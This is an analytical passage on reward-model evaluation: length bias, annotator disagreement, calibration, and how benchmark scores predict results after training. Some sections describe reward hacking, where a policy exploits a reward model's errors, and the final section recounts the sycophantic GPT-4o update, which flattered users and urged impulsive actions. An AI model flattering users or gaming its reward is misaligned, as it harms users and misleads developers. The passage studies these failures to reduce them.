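To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per attribute, plus some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average RewardBench scores barely changed, though scores on one kind of pair could still have fallen.

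The results differ a great deal by attribute. (The unanimous counts are calculated from published agreement rates.)

| Attribute | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous pairs | Miscalibration rate before | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 40 | 12.6% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 19 | 40.6% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Length | 89 | 14 | About 42% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
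| Jargon | 91 | 29 | Above 50% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 | Above 50% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than noise. For length, skew fell by 15.2 points but miscalibration fell by only 3.4. So in every 100 pairs, a net 15 verdicts moved from the longer version to the shorter one, and about 9 of these corrected a mistake while 6 created one. Since about 57% of the models' original choices of the longer version were mistakes, switching 15 of them at random would have corrected almost as many. This makes sense because the added attribute always belongs to the losing response in the new training examples, which teaches a model to avoid long responses without teaching it to recognise when the extra length is useful.

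### How reliable is a majority of three?

The three annotators were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 length pairs. If each had picked a version by coin flip, they would have agreed on about 22. Some of the other 75 majorities may be two votes for one version and one for a tie, but many of these labels could easily have gone the other way with different annotators.

People preferred the shorter version in 59 of the 89 pairs, a margin that coin flips would produce less than 1% of the time. Human votes can therefore establish that people lean towards the shorter version of such pairs, even when they are poor evidence about any particular pair. Skew depends only on this overall preference, but the miscalibration rate depends on every label. A second panel of three might disagree with the first on many pairs, and without one it is hard to know how much of the 42% reflects errors by the reward models.

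Vagueness had the most unanimous votes and the largest improvement, but here the researchers did the annotation themselves because the questions required knowledge of language processing. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognise a deliberately vague response.

### When the better answer is also the longer one

Experts can also fail to recognise the better output. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level specified how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to provide. In 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When lawyers instead scored each output against an expert-written checklist, their scores matched the intended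 order only 54.2% of the time.

But the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a rule that always picks the longer output would beat the lawyers by 32 points. Among AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the outputs in the intended order 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 59.9%. Opus may be the better judge of legal work, or it may favour longer documents more, and we can't tell which from these comparisons.

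Two details complicate the idea that the lawyers merely rewarded length. First, their preference for the better output did not grow steadily with the difference in length. They preferred it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. They may still have favoured the longer output regardless of how much longer it was. Second, experience seemed to matter. Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice preferred the better (and longer) output only 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this may not hold more widely.

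Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent output by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 1,800. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

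To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points. Half the difference between the two win rates gives the part associated with length, L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points for everything else. About 66% of the advantage was therefore associated with length, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 43% to 94%. Under this model, lawyers would prefer the excellent output 57.0% of the time if lengths were balanced.

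The symmetry assumption is doubtful because the 800 words Claude added may have changed the output's quality as well as its length. Suppose they included an exception or a counterargument that made the weaker output win 10 points more often on merit. The fall of 26.6 points would then equal 2L + 10, so L would be 8.3 points and length's share 41%. If they were padding that made the output win 10 points less often, the fall would equal 2L − 10, so L would be 18.3 points and length's share 90%.

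Good legal work often covers unusual cases and competing interpretations, which takes space. L may therefore include a justified preference for more thorough analysis, even if the symmetry assumption holds exactly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues describe the 66% as associated with length rather than as bias.

### Votes alone cannot separate merit from a shared bias

A larger study of the same kind would not necessarily settle this. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general limit on what votes can reveal. Suppose response A is long and response B is short. Annotator k prefers A with probability

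P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ)

where r is the true value of a response and θₖ is that annotator's bias towards long ones. If every long response is worth c more than we thought, and every annotator's bias is c smaller, all the probabilities stay the same. For example, a long response might win 73% of the time because its length makes it better by 1.0 on the scale of r. It would also win 73% of the time if length added nothing and every annotator had a bias of 1.0.

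If annotators' comparisons overlap enough, their votes can show that one annotator favours length more than another. But the votes can't determine the annotators' average bias towards length, and adding more annotators doesn't help.

In MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified annotators, annotators preferred responses at least one and a half times as long as the alternative by 2.7 to 1. Treating the whole ratio as bias assumes that the extra text was worthless. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that how much of a shared preference to remove is a normative choice. They suggest that judgements from a few annotators known to be unbiased could settle the amount, but showing that someone is unbiased requires evidence from outside the votes, such as answers with checkable errors.

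### Telling annotators to ignore length

Instructions can reduce the influence of length on human judgements, but they also change what those judgements measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their annotators to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choices in writing, but did not tell them to disregard length. The human skew of 33.7% therefore measures which version people wanted, including any dislike of padding. The 90.5% agreement among Cai and colleagues' volunteers, who were told to ignore length, concerns only content.

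In an invented example, an 80-word answer and a 400-word answer give the same correct advice, but the longer one repeats it several times. Annotators told to ignore length should call this a tie. If they had to choose, their votes would split about evenly, so a preference model that always picked the short answer would score about 50% on such pairs. Without the instruction, most people might choose the short answer, and the same model would score close to 100%.

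A developer who wants to know which answer users would rather read can use labels collected without the instruction. Labels collected with it are better suited to testing whether a model recognises sound content at any length.

AI judges have a related difficulty. In the 2025 study *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation*, researchers told two AI judges to ignore the length of simulated job interviews. Longer interviews then ranked slightly lower, but interviews with longer individual turns ranked higher, and this second effect was stronger. The instruction about total length evidently did not make the judges indifferent to every kind of length.

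### How disagreement limits accuracy

Recent studies often report modest agreement between annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected votes on 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Three experts with at least a master's degree judged each pair. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, which makes disagreement more likely.

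Lv and colleagues describe 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. This is a mistake, because the labels are majority votes and a majority is more predictable than a single expert. The true ceiling depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Here are two invented populations of experts that would produce the same agreement figures:

| | Every pair equally difficult | Clear pairs and even splits |
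|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferences | 83% favour the same report in each pair | All agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on 57% |
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three experts agree | 57% | 57% |
| Highest expected accuracy on majority labels | 92% | 71% |

In the first population, the majority of three experts usually picks the more popular report, so a model that always predicts the more popular one is right 92% of the time. In the second population, nobody can predict how three experts will vote on an evenly split pair. If experts vote independently, every other mixture with the same agreement gives a ceiling between 71.4% and 92%, so 71.4% is the lowest possible ceiling.

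The best model's accuracy was 65.68%, and Lv and colleagues attribute most of its remaining error to ambiguous pairs. That would be reasonable if the ceiling on accuracy were 71%, but if it were 92%, most of the error would be the model's own. Five or more votes per pair could distinguish the two populations, but three can't, because both would produce the same share of unanimous votes.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes per pair. Its ceiling is the average share of votes for the winner, 74.1%, which the paper presents as one rater's agreement with the majority of the other four. This is too high for close votes, because the majority includes the rater's own vote. In a 3–2 vote, the formula gives 60%, but no rater agrees with a majority of the others, who split 2–2 if the rater chose the winner and 3–1 against the rater otherwise. Yang and colleagues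 exclude the annotator's own vote. In their legal comparisons, an annotator agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time and with one other annotator 55.3% of the time. Annotators usually saw different versions of the outputs, which probably lowered both figures.

Ties can account for much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, after the researchers left out a sixth who agreed less with the others. Agreement among the five was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of the disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, agreement was considerably higher, with an average Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.68. A test that discards ties will therefore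 have a higher ceiling than one that requires a model to predict them.

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% for preferences they had originally called strong and 58.6% for slight ones. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the labels more consistent but leaves out the close decisions where a small length bias could matter most.

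Preference models also tend to do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between human scores and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.43 over 500 comparisons and 0.25 over the 60% with the most disagreement. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because inconsistent human scores are harder to predict. Disagreement can also cause problems during training. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of pairs that expressed opposite preferences, the models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

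### Well-calibrated probabilities without any knowledge of quality

A model that predicts probabilities can represent disagreement among people. If 70% of people would choose one response, the ideal prediction is 70%, and a single vote for the other response doesn't make it wrong. Probability calibration checks such predictions over many pairs, but it is a weak test on its own.

Suppose longer responses win 60% of the pairs in a dataset. A model that gives every longer response a 60% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, even though it only counts words. Now divide 1,000 invented pairs by what the longer response adds, and compare this model with an informed one that recognises the difference:

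| | Extra text is padding (500 pairs) | Extra text is useful (500 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Length-only model predicts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Informed model predicts | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Both models are well calibrated over all the pairs. The length-only model is off by 30 percentage points in each group, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in the total. The informed model is well calibrated in both groups. Its pairwise accuracy is 80%, compared with 60% for the length-only model, and its average training loss is 0.47, compared with 0.67.

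*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictions are. A preference model's predictions are sharper when they are closer to 0% or 100%. Sharpness is only useful if the predictions are also calibrated, since a model can be confidently wrong. The training loss reflects both, so researchers should report the loss alongside a calibration check.

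Checking calibration within groups is a stricter test. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses the term multicalibration for predictions that are calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. For preference models, the list could include pairs with large length differences, pairs with small ones, pairs that answer medical questions, and pairs whose extra text an independent reader marked as padding.

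The choice of groups determines what the test can detect. If researchers group pairs only by length difference, a model can pass by memorising how often the longer response wins at each difference, without using the content of either response. Detecting such a model requires groups based on content, like the two in the example. Calibration is also measured against the voters' choices, even if those choices are biased. If everyone in the example overvalued padding, so that padded responses won 55% of the time instead of 30%, a calibrated model would have to predict 55%.

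### Why groups must not depend on the label

It may seem natural to check calibration separately on pairs that the longer response won and pairs that it lost. But these groups depend on the votes that the model is trying to predict, and even the informed model appears to fail:

| Group | Pairs | Informed model's average prediction for the longer response | Longer response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response won | 600 | 75% | 100% |
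| Shorter response won | 400 | 37.5% | 0% |

The first group includes 150 padded responses that happened to win, though the correct prediction for each was still a 30% chance of winning. The second includes 50 useful responses that happened to lose. The model might seem to favour length if judged on the second group alone, because it gave the losing longer responses an average 37.5% chance of winning. A model could pass in both groups only by predicting the result of every vote correctly.

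These are the length-sorted subsets under another name, so this is the same problem as with the accuracy gap between them.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation. One forecaster makes the best possible predictions of a number, and another adds 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the average error is 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the exaggerator. But in cases where the outcome was among the largest 5%, the good forecaster's error is 1.35 and the exaggerator's is 1.16. Judging forecasters only after extreme events therefore rewards those who always predict them. A follow-up, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), shows that separating predictions by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

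Grouping pairs by the prompt, the two responses or the model's own prediction avoids this problem, because all of these exist before the vote. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, compare accuracy on pairs in which one response is much longer with accuracy on pairs of more similar length. Under ordinary training, their smaller chatbot's implicit preferences were 12.6 points more accurate on the pairs with a large length difference. After bias correction, the difference in accuracy was 2 points or less. Such a difference doesn't prove bias, because pairs with very different lengths may also differ more in quality and so be easier to judge. But unlike the gap between length-sorted subsets, it doesn't result from sorting the pairs by their outcome.

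Grouping pairs by the margin of the human vote can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose each of three annotators has a 70% chance of choosing the longer response in every pair. The longer response should win the majority 78% of the time, so a model that predicts 78% is perfectly calibrated. Among unanimous pairs, however, the longer response wins 93% of the time, so the same model looks underconfident. Researchers who want to check calibration separately on easy and difficult pairs can avoid this by having one panel of annotators sort the pairs and another label them.

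## Which scores predict what happens after training?

Pairwise accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, but in use a reward model scores new ones. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses the scores to train the language model, which researchers call the policy. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds of response that are missing from the test set.

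### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to a type of padded answer that makes up 1% of the policy's responses. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model's accuracy is at least 98%. But best-of-16 selection picks a padded answer for 15% of prompts, and best-of-100 does so for 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the share further, because rewarding padded answers makes them more common in the next round. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model, which limits how far it drifts but doesn't correct the reward model's error.

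Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found this pattern in programming problems. They had reward models pick the best of up to 32 responses, and many of the models became less likely to pick a correct one as the number of responses grew.

Training can also push a policy outside the range of responses that a split covers. Cai and colleagues trained policies on LIFT-plus pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and tested them on prompts with "or less" limits averaging 180 words. The policy built on Llama-3.1-8B-Base obeyed 98.75% of the limits, but its responses averaged fewer than seven words, and GPT-4o preferred them to the starting model's responses in 0.25% of cases. A reward model trained on the same kind of data scored 91% on the length-instruction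 split, but that split has few if any seven-word answers, so it barely tests for this problem.

### Did better quality scores lead to better policies?

Cai and colleagues used six of their reward models to train the same small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with PPO. GPT-4o then compared each trained policy's responses to AlpacaEval prompts with those of the untrained policy.

| Reward model | Quality split | Policy's win rate | Average response length |
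|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, ordinary | 60.75% | 38.28% | 671 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, ODIN | 63.56% | 41.57% | 343 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, response-conditioned | 71.47% | 44.06% | 308 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 59.31% | 40.31% | 597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 67.55% | 45.03% | 336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, response-conditioned | 73.07% | 49.26% | 277 |

(All six reward models started from Instruct versions. The lengths appear to be in words. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the policy got worse.)

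Scores on the quality split rank the policies in nearly the same order as GPT-4o did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Ranking them from shortest to longest responses matches GPT-4o's order slightly better, at 0.94. GPT-4o's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, so some of the wins may have been due to brevity. With six policies, all from one starting model, we can't separate the effect of quality from that of brevity.

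The DPO policies provide some evidence that GPT-4o didn't judge responses only by how short they were. For all four starting models, the LIFT-plus policies wrote the shortest responses to ordinary prompts, but the response-conditioned policies won more often. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the LIFT-plus policy averaged 154 words and won 48% of comparisons, while the response-conditioned policy averaged 205 words and won 64%.

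### Testing the trained models on real users

Frick and colleagues replaced the AI judge with people. They selected nine popular reward models and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored them. The top response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
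3. DPO trained a copy of the starting model on these pairs.

The team put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three untrained models, and collected 12,190 blind votes. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The lowest-rated trained model was the one trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

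The researchers checked which benchmark scores predicted these ratings. Pairwise accuracy on Arena votes did best, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. How well a reward model reproduced the Arena ranking of 20 existing chatbots barely predicted them, even though that also measures agreement with people.

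A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt predicted results after training slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. This would be a good reason to report splits separately, but the evidence for it is weak. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 could be due to chance. The researchers also compared many metrics on the same nine models, and the best one will tend to look better than it is.

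The test also had the advantage that the benchmark pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark closely matched both the training and the outcome.

### Selection is easier to predict than training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in both uses. For selection, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the responses they selected. Scores in individual domains were most useful for predicting results on related tasks. The Math score, for instance, strongly predicted results in mathematics and coding.

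The team used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as a DPO model trained on the same preference data.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They were based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model, which descends from the same base model but went through different later training. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, rather than simply download the highest-scoring one.

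A shared lineage isn't always necessary, however. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen2 policy, and it achieved higher win rates with the Qwen2.5-7B reward models than with the Qwen2-1.5B ones under all three training methods. The larger models may have had other advantages that outweighed the mismatch.

A benchmark for a single criterion can be a weak predictor too. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of responses that are both of fairly high general quality, but only one of which meets a particular user's needs. They used six reward models to select responses from a small policy and to train it, and an AI judge scored the results against the same personal criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14.

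Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with later performance, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from about 1,000 pairs. That many pairs makes each model's accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six models.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

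Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so no reward model can do better than one that ranks every response correctly. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore work poorly for training.

Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a policy tends to write. For a policy π, a prompt x and a reward model r, it is the average squared distance from the mean score:

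Var = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])²], with y and y′ drawn from π

In the simplest version of the theory, each response has its own adjustable weight. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training changes that weight at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, every change is tiny.

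This example uses three invented reward models and four responses, ranked from A (best) to D (worst). The policy generates A, B and C equally often and almost never generates D.

| | Accurate but flat | Accurate and spread out | Spread out with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of B | 0.81 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score of C | 0.80 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score of D | −1 | −1 | −1 |
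| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Initial push towards A | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most of the flat model's score range separates D from the other responses, which doesn't help train a policy that doesn't produce D. The model with an error pushes the policy towards the best response 60 times as hard. Razin and colleagues prove in general that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3). The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

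To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, an alternative to PPO that takes less compute. They used an existing reward model in place of human preferences so they could measure "true" reward exactly. They trained five of their reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked everything correctly, but they had compressed its scores.

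| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate but compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of the compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but all these correlations come from only six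 reward models.

The table also shows that the models' relative scores depend on the source of the responses. The last of the five trained models scores 13 points higher than the first on the existing dataset, but 7 points lower on the policy's own responses. Reward models that did well only on the existing dataset were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls.

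High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward. A reward model whose scores vary widely with response length could fail in the same way, because a policy could quickly learn to write more.

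### When errors are harmless or helpful

Some mistakes that lower a reward model's accuracy have little or no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such cases. If a response scores below the policy's average, training generally won't make it more common, so the size of the error rarely matters unless the response is actually among the best. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response.

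An error can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre response. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the rule above, the initial push is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28 towards the mediocre response and only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 towards the excellent one. The policy first learns to write the mediocre response and can then keep writing it for a long time, because almost everything it writes has the same reward. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent one scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

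By the same logic, a reward model that overrates a bad response can slow training even if it still scores an excellent one higher. A pairwise test on those two responses would count the reward model as correct.

Shang and colleagues turned this into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using a reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

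In a related experiment on rewards that combine several criteria, the researchers trained a small model on prompts with two formatting rules, giving half the reward for each rule it obeyed. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that rule, while rewarding it only when it obeyed both taught it both. In other cases the half rewards worked better. If a reward model gives separate credit for content and for obeying a word limit, a policy might similarly learn only to obey the limit.

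### Why the studies reach different answers

| Study | Use | Reward models | Source of the benchmark score | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Arena votes | About 0.8 at best |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | RewardBench | Negative |
| Razin and colleagues | RLOO | 6 | Existing responses to the training prompts | −0.51 |
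| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 | Existing responses to the training prompts | Below 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 and PPO | 6 | Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 and 0.37 |

(The last two rows give rank correlations. The outcomes also differ, from test results to human votes and simulated preferences.)

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study used its reward models. Selecting among responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, which is what accuracy measures, and the policy that writes them stays fixed. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and the policy changes as it learns.

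The choice of reward models also affects the correlation. The 113 models in the first row ranged from poor to excellent, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to find. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong models that would be hard to tell apart. The PPO results on RewardBench 2 suggest that a benchmark can rule out bad reward models without reliably ranking the good ones.

Prompts and responses explain another part of the difference. The Arena votes matched the training prompts and the eventual voters, while RewardBench matched neither. Matching the prompts isn't enough, though. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on the training prompts, but on responses from other models, and still found a negative correlation.

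A developer with a quality split and a length-instruction split would come closest to training conditions by testing the preference model on prompts from the planned training run and responses from the policy itself. The developer would also need to repeat the test during training, since the policy's responses change.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User approval can also hide a failure on one criterion. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

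An earlier company statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), explains that OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a response at the time. Someone with a bad plan may well like a response that praises it, so ratings can rise even as the advice gets worse.

An evaluation set could measure this criterion directly by pairing a response that endorses a user's mistake with one that corrects it, and using labels from people who have no stake in the user's plan. The set would need to include some responses from the updated model to catch a change like the one in April 2025.
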